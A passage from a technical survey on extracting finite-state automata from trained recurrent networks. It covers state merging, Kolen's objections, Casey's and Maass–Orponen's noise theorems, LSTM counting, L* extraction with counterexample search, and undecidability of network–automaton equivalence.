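With 300 sampled strings, state merging found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in all five runs. For grammar 7 it succeeded in three of five, and its average accuracy was 99.62%, compared with 57.35% for k-means. All the networks were perfectly accurate on their own held-out strings, so these tests can't show whether the method would also reproduce a network's mistakes.

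### How training reduces the number of states

Merrill and Tsilivis trained their networks for about 20 epochs beyond the one or two needed to reach perfect accuracy. On grammar 6, they needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton after 20 epochs than after two, although the network's accuracy was the same. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging but before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued, despite some sharp temporary rises. The trend was not clear for grammar 7.

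This means more of the hidden vectors came to point in nearly the same direction. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that the weights keep growing during training and push the units closer to −1 or 1. This change isn't visible in the final answers, so two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how closely they resemble a finite-state machine.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted a machine after every epoch. Their network learned parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, from all strings of up to ten symbols. They counted two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was below a small threshold. At first the machine grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string. When the error on the training strings reached zero, states began to merge until all the transitions led to existing states.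 At that point the network started to give correct answers on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

To explain the merging, van Rossem and Saxe model two nearby hidden vectors that training can move freely. In the model, the squared distance between them ends up at

½A + √(¼A² + B²),

where B measures how much the correct outputs for the two strings differ after the same continuations. A depends on the initial distances and the learning rates. The final distance is zero if B = 0 and A is negative.

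B is zero if the two strings need the same output after every continuation in the training data. This is the Myhill–Nerode condition, limited to the strings the network has seen. The hidden vectors of two such strings can merge because the network's output changes smoothly with the hidden vector. If one vector already produces the right output, moving the other toward it improves the other's output.

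The condition on A is roughly C < N·G^(n−m), where N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is a constant. G is less than 1 and reflects the size of the initial weights. Merging is therefore easier with more data, smaller initial weights and longer strings.

The experiments fit this fairly well. All 103,460 merged pairs required the same outputs after every continuation. But many other pairs that could have merged did not, especially those involving short strings, so the final machine had far more than the two states that parity requires. Minimisation reduced it to two. The two-state machine describes what the network computes, but the larger one is closer to how its hidden vectors are arranged. The model is a simplification because it treats each pair separately, whereas in a real network all the vectors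 depend on the same weights.

### From clusters to code

The methods above give each state an arbitrary name. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a program, MIPS, that looks for numbers that describe the states, so that a short formula can replace the transition table. MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights. It then converts the hidden vectors into bits or integers, searches for formulas that give the next state and the output, and writes these formulas as Python code.

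For integers, MIPS looks for a matrix A and a vector b such that every hidden vector h is approximately Ak + b, where k is a list of whole numbers. If a network has one hidden unit with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the differences are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can use A = 1.5 and b = 0.2, which gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. This is a form of quantisation in which the spacing is derived from the network's hidden values instead of chosen by the analyst. The integer 3 doesn't appear in the recordings, but a formula can still predict what happens there, while a table of clusters would have no entry for it.

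In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS turned these clusters into a Python program that uses the addition method taught at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof does not show that the network also works at every length.

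The team excluded tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of the remaining 62. It solved running addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, so success on the running example is weak evidence that the method works on slightly larger machines. In some failures, noise in the hidden vectors put a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fitted all the entries. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network seemed to store a continuous quantity. Dividing its range into cells would still give a table, but the table wouldn't describe the computation well.

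Other recent work changes the network or the type of machine. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's design and training to make its states easier to extract, because the aim is to build an accurate machine that turns input strings into output strings. This is useful for engineering, but it doesn't explain networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) deal with inputs that are real numbers. An ordinary DFA needs an arrow for every possible symbol, so they extract lattice automata, which can handle infinite alphabets.

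### States that the decoder cannot separate

Extraction can also produce fewer states than the minimal automaton has. Unlike the methods above, Michalenko and colleagues started with the minimal DFA and used a decoder to read its states from the hidden vectors. The decoder's accuracy was often low, particularly for larger automata. They then merged the two DFA states whose combination most improved accuracy, and repeated this until only two groups remained. A few merges were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy.

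Merging any states makes decoding easier, because the decoder has fewer states to choose between. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their merges with random ones, which helped less. Many of their merges also made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the decoder confused two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to confuse states that occur at the same position in the string.

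They conclude that the networks represent a coarser version of the minimal automaton. But a network that really merged the two email states couldn't distinguish which part of the address it was reading, so it would make mistakes on some continuations. Either the network doesn't fully recognise the language, or its vectors still contain a difference that the decoders didn't detect. Both are plausible, because each network was trained on only 1,000 strings and only had to reach a certain level of accuracy.

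High transitional accuracy doesn't show that the coarser machine is enough either. To calculate this score, Michalenko and colleagues decode the original DFA state, apply the DFA's transition rule, and only then merge the states. Suppose a decoder reads all three remainders of the modulo-3 machine perfectly, and we merge remainders 1 and 2. The score is still 100%, even though the current merged state doesn't always determine the next one. Testing the coarser machine on its own would require merging the states before applying the transition rule.

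## When continuous dynamics behave as a finite machine

An extraction program returns a finite machine whether or not the network has anything like separate states, because dividing up the hidden space always gives a finite list of cells. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that such a machine can be an illusion, because hidden vectors that lie close together may lead to different later behavior, and because the machine may depend more on how the researcher divides the space than on the network.

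### Nearby vectors with different futures

Kolen defines a state by its possible futures, as the Myhill–Nerode theorem does. Clustering instead groups vectors by distance, which works only if nearby vectors have the same possible futures.

Kolen showed how this can fail, using a network with three state units and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step they were still close together and all gave B. They first fell on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. If an extraction program treated the ball as one state, that state would lead to several others, with no input to explain the difference.

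Smaller cells don't by themselves make the machine deterministic. One of Kolen's simpler examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. If we divide the range into 1,000 equal cells, doubling stretches each cell over exactly two cells, so every cell has two possible successors. The same is true of a million cells, or of any finite division into equal cells, even though the system itself is deterministic.

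This refutes the assumption that a fine enough grid will always find a machine, but it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. Kolen's three-unit network had not learned a language, and its weights make small differences grow, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. Researchers have to test whether a particular trained network has that property. Kolen also accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain a finite machine and then discards the network.

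### The observers' paradox

Kolen and Jordan Pollack raise the second objection in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993), the conference version of their article "The Observers' Paradox". They imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record consists of runs such as rrrrrlllll, which they call sentences. Because the dot spends equal time on each side, the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence differ by at most one.

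Sentences collected from wheels turning at many different speeds can have runs of any length, but the number of l's has to match the number of r's to within one. No finite-state machine can check this, for the same reason that none can recognise Rabin and Scott's language with equal runs of 0s. The sentences form a context-free language, which a machine with a stack can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sentences have three runs of nearly equal length, and the language is context-sensitive, the next class up. The wheels haven't changed, so Kolen and Pollack conclude that the complexity class is not an intrinsic property of a physical system. They obtained the same effect from a single dot whose speed varies slowly and chaotically.

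The argument is right about the records, but the homomorphism condition is more demanding than a record. Suppose one wheel turns 30 degrees between checks. "Left" is not a state of a deterministic machine for this wheel, because the dot sometimes stays on the left and sometimes crosses over. Twelve cells of 30 degrees each satisfy the condition and form a ring of 12 states. The minimal machines for the two-region and three-region records both have 12 states. The two observers would agree on the ring and differ only in the output they attach to each state. The jump in complexity came from pooling wheels of different speeds, or from letting the speed vary.

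The observer can't make every wheel finite-state either. If a wheel turns by one radian between checks, the dot never returns to exactly the same place, and the left-right record never starts repeating. A finite deterministic machine without inputs must eventually repeat, so it can't produce this record.

Part of the paradox remains because someone still has to choose the inputs and outputs, as with the button circuit and its counter. For a network trained to accept or reject strings, the task largely determines what they are.

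### One unit that stores a bit

The reply to Kolen's first objection comes from networks in which small differences shrink instead of growing. The simplest has one unit and one weight:

h′ = tanh(wh).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At w = 2, the unit has two stable values, near 0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable one at 0. Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the map, w(1 − h′²). The slope is about 0.17 near the stable values, so errors there shrink about sixfold per step, while at 0 it is 2, so errors double.

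At w = 0.5, the only fixed value is 0 and the slope there is 0.5, so every starting value decays toward 0. The table also includes w = 0.95, where the bit is lost more slowly.

| Step | w = 2, from 0.1 | w = 0.5, from 0.96 | w = 0.95, from 0.96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.0009 | 0.26 |
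| 100 | 0.96 | below 10⁻³⁰ | about 0.002 |

Negating the starting value negates every later value. So at w = 2, the sign of h is a bit that the unit holds indefinitely. If an input term u is added inside the tanh, a single input of −3 flips the unit from 0.96 to −0.79, and it then settles at −0.96. A single input of −1 lowers it only to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.96.

With exact arithmetic, the sign also survives at w = 0.5, because a positive number stays positive, so a decoder could read it after any number of steps. But after ten steps, noise of 0.001 is enough to reverse it. Whether this unit is a two-state machine therefore depends on whether there is noise.

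The third column shows the difficult case for extraction. On strings of up to ten symbols, positive and negative values would form two well-separated groups, and clustering would find a two-state machine. By step 100 the groups have almost merged. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) studied trained networks of this kind, whose regions act as states at first but degrade when the same symbol is repeated many times. Extraction can still recover the correct machine from such a network, as it did from Wang and colleagues' network that failed on strings of 200 symbols.

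Larger weights make the storage more reliable. At w = 4, errors near the stable values shrink by a factor of almost 190 per step. This fits Merrill and Tsilivis's suggestion about the effect of growing weights.

### What a robust machine requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network must have this kind of structure if it runs a finite machine robustly. The theorem assumes that the network recognises a regular language (one that some DFA recognises) and always gives the right answer, even when noise moves the hidden vector by up to some fixed distance at each step.

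*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* restates the conclusion that the hidden space must contain a separate region for each state of the DFA. The regions don't overlap, and each is closed (it includes its boundary) and has a nonempty interior (it contains at least a small ball). The network started from any vector in a region gives the same outputs as the DFA started in the corresponding state.

With w = 2 and noise of up to 0.2 added after each step, the regions can run from 0.5 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −0.5. The update maps the positive region to values between 0.76 and 0.98, and the noise can't push those out of the region. With w = 0.5, no such regions exist. Repeated updates bring both positive and negative values toward 0, so a closed region that values never leave has to include 0, and the two regions would overlap there.

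This answers Kolen's first objection for robust networks. If the regions are closed, bounded and don't overlap, there are gaps between them, so a grid with small enough cells never puts two states in one cell. Tiňo and colleagues report that Casey used this to show that the grid method of Giles and colleagues is consistent. The theorem doesn't specify how fine the grid must be for a given network, and it can't establish that a network is robust.

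Casey also proved that for each loop in the machine (an arrow from a state to itself), the network must have an attracting set, which nearby vectors move toward when the loop's symbol repeats. The modulo-3 machine has three loops on the symbol 0, so a robust network needs three attracting sets for repeated 0s. In experiments by Tiňo and colleagues, loops appeared as attracting points and cycles as attracting periodic orbits, so repeated 1s should take the modulo-3 network around an orbit of three points.

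The two-unit network used earlier to illustrate grid cells fails this test. Reading a 0 leaves its vector unchanged, so errors neither grow nor shrink. Noise of up to 0.01 per step could therefore move the vector from the position for remainder 2 to the one for remainder 1 over a run of 32 zeros.

### How noise limits a network to finite-state power

Casey's theorem assumes that a network recognises a regular language. Casey also claimed the converse as a corollary, that a network robust to noise can recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found an error in the proof. It relied on the claim that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint regions with nonempty interiors. This is false because the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on form an infinite sequence of disjoint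 intervals between 0 and 1. Casey (1998) acknowledged the mistake and gave a new proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

The faulty argument lacked a minimum size for the regions, and noise can supply one. Suppose noise can move the vector to any point within a distance ε, and the answers are always right. After each string, the possible vectors then fill a ball of radius ε. If two strings are not equivalent, their balls can't overlap, because a vector in the overlap would lead to both acceptance and rejection after the same continuation. A bounded space can hold only finitely many non-overlapping balls of the same size, so the language has finitely many Myhill–Nerode classes and is therefore regular.

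Maass and Orponen proved a more general result that also covers networks that sometimes make mistakes. Their assumptions are:

- The hidden vectors stay within a bounded set.
- The noise has a probability density that satisfies a mild continuity condition.
- The network answers each string correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ greater than 0.

Under these conditions the language is regular, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the network has unlimited computation time. Without noise, networks with such weights can recognize non-regular languages. *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003) extended the regular-language limit to probabilistic automata on general state spaces.

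The result guarantees that some DFA recognises the language, but not that the DFA is small or that its states correspond to regions of the hidden space, which limits its use for extracting a machine. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any vector can occur after any string, and no map from individual vectors to states can always be right. Maass and Orponen work with probability distributions over vectors instead.

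The type of noise also determines which regular languages a network can recognise. Maass and Orponen show that if the noise has a hard limit, every regular language has a network that recognises it without error at some noise level above zero. Casey had this kind of noise in mind, such as rounding errors on a digital computer.

Gaussian noise is much more restrictive. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise can't even recognise the strings that begin with 0. At every step there is some probability c, perhaps tiny, that the next vector comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on the present one. The starting vector's influence therefore falls at least as fast as (1 − c)ʳ over r steps. Once r is large enough, only the last r symbols can affect whether the network accepts.

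This also rules out the modulo-3 language. A string of r zeros belongs to it, but a 1 followed by r zeros does not, and both end in the same r symbols. In practice, the limit may matter only for very long strings. If c is 10⁻¹², the bound allows a loss of only about one part in a billion over 1,000 steps. The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, so a network can still behave as a modulo-3 machine on every string anyone will ever give it.

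### Flip-flops and metastability

Flip-flops are analogue circuits too, and engineers design them to work like the unit with w = 2. A typical flip-flop stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, each driving the other. The loop has two stable voltages, which stand for 0 and 1. After a small disturbance, amplification pushes the voltage back toward the nearer one, so a netlist analyst can treat the flip-flop as a bit and ignore its voltage.

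A balance point lies between the stable voltages, like h = 0 in the tanh unit. If the input to a flip-flop changes too close to the clock tick, the loop can end up near that point and take an unpredictable time to settle, which is called metastability. The distance from the balance point grows roughly as d₀e^(t/τ), where d₀ is the initial distance and τ is a time constant of the circuit. Reaching a clear 0 or 1 at distance D therefore takes a time of about τ ln(D/d₀). The tanh unit behaves the same way, and starting it 1,000 times closer to 0 adds about ten steps.

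No finite waiting time is always enough, because d₀ can be arbitrarily small. But the chance that the loop has not settled falls exponentially with the wait. Engineers often pass an outside signal through two flip-flops in a row, which gives the first one a full clock cycle to settle. A push button needs this protection because people don't press it in time with the clock.

Metastability can delay a circuit's transitions and can also put the circuit in a state that its finite-state model excludes. Suppose x in the modulo-3 circuit comes from an undecided flip-flop, and the gates for q₁ read it as 1 while the gates for q₀ read it as 0. From state 01, both next bits are then 1, and the circuit enters 11. A search from reset correctly omits 11 under the assumption that all gates read the same value of x.

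### Clusters in untrained networks

Shrinking differences make reliable storage possible, but they also produce clusters without any learning. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran a network with two state units and random weights on strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state language that psychologists use in learning experiments. The hidden vectors formed groups that matched the grammar's states, although the network was untrained. Earlier researchers had attributed such groups to training. The last two symbols determine the state in this grammar, so a network that groups its vectors by recent input also groups them by state.

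Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the general reason. Suppose each symbol's update is a contraction, which multiplies the distance between any two vectors by at most C, where C is less than 1. This is the case when a network with sigmoid units starts with small weights, as is common. If two strings end in the same r symbols, their hidden vectors are then at most

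Cʳ√N

apart, where N is the number of units and each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. With 16 units and C = 0.5, ten shared symbols bring the vectors within 0.004 of each other, whatever came before.

Even a single tanh unit can behave as a finite machine. Suppose its state updates as h′ = tanh(0.5h + u), where u is 1 for the symbol 1 and −1 for the symbol 0, and h starts at 0. After every string that ends in 11, h is between 0.84 and 0.90. After any other string that ends in 1, it is between 0.50 and 0.77, and after all remaining strings it is 0 or less. If the output accepts when h is above 0.8, the unit recognises the strings that end in 11, and the three groups of values correspond to the three states of the minimal DFA.

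That machine accurately describes the unit. Its regions are closed and separate, and every transition is correct. However, it is not evidence that training created the states. Kolen notes that once the clusters exist, one can always construct an output function that labels them correctly.

Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network both with models extracted from the same network before training and with Markov models that predict the next symbol from a variable number of recent ones. The modulo-3 language is a good test because no fixed number of recent symbols determines the remainder. A contractive network maps a long string of 0s and the same string with a 1 in front to nearly the same state, although their remainders differ.

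### Networks that count

Some networks do their task well but have too many states for a finite machine. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. These networks use the movement of the hidden vector, not only a fixed set of regions.

An idealised unit can track whether its input contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s by halving its value for every 0 and doubling it for every 1. It returns to its starting value when the numbers are equal. After 50 zeros, however, a starting value of 1 has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁵, so a tiny amount of noise destroys the count.

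LSTMs can count in a sturdier way. They update their cell state by

c′ = f·c + i·g,

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1 and g is a new value between −1 and 1. If both gates are at 1, the cell adds 1 when g = 1 and subtracts 1 when g = −1. Successive counts stay one unit apart however high the total goes. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav showed in 2018 that LSTMs can count like this with finite-precision numbers, while GRUs and Elman networks with tanh units cannot. In 2019, William Merrill reached a similar division by studying networks whose gates and units are pushed to their limits. In that analysis, LSTMs behave like machines with counters, and the other two types like finite-state machines.

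An LSTM that counts without limit can recognise strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. As with Rabin and Scott's example, no finite machine recognises this language, so none matches the LSTM exactly. Maass and Orponen's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires an upper bound on the state and the LSTM's cell state has none. The count also has no attracting values to pull it back after an error, so if noise adds 0.01 to the cell at every step, the count is off by 1 after 100 steps.

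On a real computer, an LSTM cell that adds 1 at every step can't count forever, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the number unchanged. If the forget gate f is 0.99 instead of 1, the count levels off much earlier, at 100.

Clustering can easily miss a counter in an LSTM's cell state, c. The hidden vector contains tanh(c), scaled by the output gate, and tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ by less than one part in 100 million. A program that clusters only the hidden vector will therefore merge counts of 10 and 11. If it clusters the cell state instead, but is given only strings with up to 20 zeros, it can find a separate cluster for each count and build a machine that is right on all of those strings but has no state for a 21st zero.

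## Learning an automaton by querying a network

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton using only questions about strings and adds a state only when the answers require one. Clustering methods instead choose a network's states from its hidden vectors.

The learner puts two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton, called the hypothesis. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string the hypothesis classifies wrongly. With a trained network as the teacher, we can easily answer a membership query by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard to answer.

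### L* on the modulo-3 language

L* keeps its membership answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix completes one of them to a string in the language but not the other, so they can't lead to the same state.

The prefixes in a set S supply the states. Their one-symbol extensions supply the transitions. L* can build a hypothesis once the table meets two conditions:

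- It is closed: the row of every extension also appears as the row of some prefix in S, so every transition leads to a known state.
- It is consistent: if two prefixes in S have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again, so no transition is ambiguous.

For the modulo-3 language, L* starts with the empty string ε as its only prefix in S and its only suffix. The language contains ε and 0 but not 1, so the row for 1 differs from the row for ε and the table isn't closed. L* moves 1 into S and queries 10 and 11. The language contains neither, so both rows match the row for 1, and the table is closed and consistent.

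The hypothesis has two states. It starts in an accepting state and stays there on 0. On 1, it moves to a rejecting state and never leaves. It therefore accepts only strings with no 1s, like the wrong machine that a coarse grid produced earlier.

The string 111 refutes it. L* adds 111 and all its prefixes to S, which makes the table inconsistent. The prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, but adding a 1 to each gives 11, which is not in the language, and 111, which is. L* fixes this by adding the suffix 1 as a column:

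| Prefix | Role | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε | in S | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | in S | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | in S | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | in S | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | extension | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | extension | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | extension | 0 | 1 |
| 1110 | extension | 1 | 0 |
| 1111 | extension | 0 | 0 |

There are now three different rows, one for each remainder, and they give the correct machine. The whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

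Strings with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, so the hypothesis never has more states than the minimal DFA. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries if the minimal DFA has n states. Being able to choose the strings makes a big difference, because finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard.

In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) implemented L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, and proved its properties for the code itself. They proved that if the target language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* stops and its result is no larger than the minimal DFA. For the result to be correct, the teacher must also never confirm a wrong hypothesis.

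With a network as teacher, the first requirement is easy to meet because we can check any counterexample by running the network on it, but the second is not. The network's language may also not be regular. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that regularity is not guaranteed even for a recurrent network that generalises well on a regular language.

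### Searching the hidden space for counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answer equivalence queries approximately by building a second automaton from the network's hidden space. At first the whole space is one cell. The program explores the cells and the hypothesis in parallel, breadth first, and records which hypothesis state goes with each cell. It can run into two kinds of conflict:

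- The network and the hypothesis disagree about a string. The program returns that string as a counterexample.
- One cell goes with two hypothesis states. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix separates those states. The program adds this suffix to the strings that led to the cell and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on any of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell contains vectors with different futures, and the program splits it.

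Each split after the first uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by as wide a margin as it can, and adds one cell. The first split is larger and cuts the space along the units whose values differ most (ten in the experiments). The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and the program splits a cell only when particular strings show that a split is needed.

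The check can still accept a wrong machine. The two-unit network from the discussion of grids has its vectors at (0.1, 0.1) for the empty string, (0.3, 0.9) for 1 and (0.4, 0.6) for 11. Suppose L* proposes the two-state hypothesis. The empty string and 1 share the only cell but lead to different hypothesis states. The network's outputs match the hypothesis on both strings, so the program splits the cell, cutting the first unit at 0.2 and the second at 0.5. The vectors for 1 and 11 now fall in the same cell, and the hypothesis puts both strings in the same state. The program finds no conflict and doesn't explore the same cell twice, so it accepts the hypothesis without running the network on 111.

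If the analyst supplies 111 as a starting example, L* proposes the three-state machine instead. The strings 1 and 11 then fall in the same cell but reach different states of that machine. Adding the suffix 1 to each gives 11 and 111, which the machine and the network both classify differently. The program therefore splits the cell and accepts the correct machine.

To guard against this weakness, Weiss and colleagues make the first split large and give the program one accepted and one rejected string to check at every equivalence query. They state that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that the network is equivalent to either.

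### What the extractions found

These experiments used two-layer GRUs and LSTMs. All classified their training strings perfectly and scored at least 99.9% on a separate set of random strings. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, the program recovered the correct automaton from a GRU with 100 units per layer in under two seconds.

Weiss and colleagues then generated random regular languages with 5 or 10 states and alphabets of 3 or 5 letters, and trained 54 networks on them. With a 30-second limit, the program accepted an automaton for exactly the target language in 36 of the 54 extractions. Many of the others timed out, but their automata still agreed with the networks on more than 99% of strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. For one LSTM, the program accepted a two-state automaton for a language that needs five states, an example of the weakness described above.

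They also tried the grid method of Omlin and Giles on the networks for 10-state languages, with two intervals per unit and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per network. The method didn't finish on any of them. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000. On the strings they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but this may be because nearly every vector had a cell to itself.

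The most useful results came from networks that looked perfect. Three of them had classified 20,000 or 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings without a mistake. Weiss and colleagues ran the extraction on each for 400 seconds:

| Language | Network | An error the program found | States in the last automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | Accepts 25.net, which has no @ | 134 |
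| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats and letters allowed | LSTM | Accepts aca11 | 118 |
| Lists in a simplified data format | GRU | Accepts a list with no closing bracket | 441 |

For the digit language, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the program searched for another 85 seconds before it found aca11. An analyst who had stopped at the correct automaton would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned the task.

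The final automata varied considerably in quality. The one for digits agreed with its network on at least 99.9% of sampled strings, and the one for lists agreed on all of them. The one for email addresses did hardly better than chance on the training strings, so it failed to describe its network, although the extraction still found mistakes the network made.

A large automaton is harder to interpret. Each of its states reflects a real difference in the network's answers, so the 441 states aren't an artefact of a bad grid. But L* doesn't tolerate noise, so a few scattered errors can each add states. The size shows that the network hasn't learned the simple rule exactly, but not what it has learned instead.

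### What random testing can guarantee

A simpler way to answer an equivalence query is to try random strings. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) is about learning which inputs a program accepts. It calls exact equivalence queries almost always infeasible in practice and describes random sampling as a replacement.

The method comes from Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. We draw strings from some fixed probability distribution and compare the hypothesis with the teacher's answer on each. A disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, we accept the hypothesis. In place of the i-th equivalence query, we draw

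qᵢ = ⌈(1/a)(ln(1/b) + i ln 2)⌉

strings, where a is the error rate we are willing to tolerate and b is the allowed chance of accepting something worse.

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the first query needs 369 strings, the second 439, and each later one about 69 more than the one before. A hypothesis with an error rate of at least a passes q tests with probability at most (1 − a)^q, which is no more than e^(−aq). The formula sets q large enough that this is at most b/2ⁱ for the i-th query. Since b/2 + b/4 + b/8 and so on adds up to b, the chance of ever accepting such a hypothesis is at most b, or 5% here, however many queries L* makes.

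The error rate applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The earlier two-state hypothesis for the modulo-3 language is wrong on about a third of uniformly random strings of length 10, so 369 tests would almost certainly expose it. If each symbol is instead a 1 with probability 0.01, a string of length 10 contains three or more 1s only about once in 9,000 draws, and all 369 tests would pass about 96% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, because the hypothesis is correct on more than 99% of such strings.

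Weiss and colleagues met this problem with balanced parentheses. Their strings used 26 letters and two brackets, and very few random strings of this kind are balanced. No DFA recognises the whole language, so L* proposed a series of automata that each handled brackets up to some nesting depth. They compared their own method with a sampler that tried up to 1,000 strings of each length:

| Network | Method | Greatest depth reached in 400 seconds | Agreement with the network on training strings |
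| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Searching the hidden space | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Searching the hidden space | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

Searching the hidden space also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted and the sampler missed. But the search doesn't bound the remaining error. It makes sense to search the hidden space until it yields no more counterexamples, then run a final round of random tests and report the sampling distribution along with the result.

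### When no program can decide equivalence

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) asked whether a better algorithm could decide exactly whether a network and an automaton are equivalent. They studied recurrent language models, which give each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including an end marker, and the string's weight is the product of the probabilities of its symbols.

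The strongest results assume one hidden layer, rational network weights, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The model doesn't have to be consistent, so the weights it gives to all strings may not add up to 1. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a model and a probabilistic finite automaton give every string the same weight.

The proof uses an automaton with one state and a one-letter alphabet, which gives the string of n letters the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Earlier work had shown that a network of this kind can simulate any Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network whose weights match the automaton's as long as the simulated machine keeps running, and differ if it halts. Deciding equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between the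 two models either, since a distance of 0 would mean they are equivalent.

Their results under different assumptions are:

| Question | Assumptions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the two models give every string the same weight? | ReLU, exact fractions | Undecidable |
| Does a DFA accept any string whose weight in the network reaches a threshold? | ReLU, exact fractions | Undecidable |
| Do the weights match on all strings up to length m? | ReLU, exact fractions | Decidable but EXP-hard |
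| Do the weights of any string differ by more than c? | Both models consistent, any computable activation function | Decidable |
| Do the weights of any string up to length N differ by more than c? | Both models consistent, any computable activation function | NP-hard |

The decidable case for consistent models has a short proof. An algorithm can list the strings in order until the listed strings account for more than 1 − c of the total probability in each model. Every remaining string then has a weight below c in both models, so its two weights can't differ by more than c. The list may be extremely long, so the result is little help in practice.

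Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. They also leave open whether an algorithm can compare a DFA with the set of strings whose weights reach a threshold. Their own result seems to rule out such an algorithm for general ReLU models, because the algorithm could compare the set with a DFA that rejects every string and so decide whether the set is empty, which they show is undecidable.

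The undecidability results require numbers of unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many configurations, so in principle we can compare it with a DFA by trying them all, but there are far too many to do this in practice. The NP-hardness result doesn't depend on unlimited precision, and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that it extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks whose values need only two bits each.

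### Weighted automata and natural language

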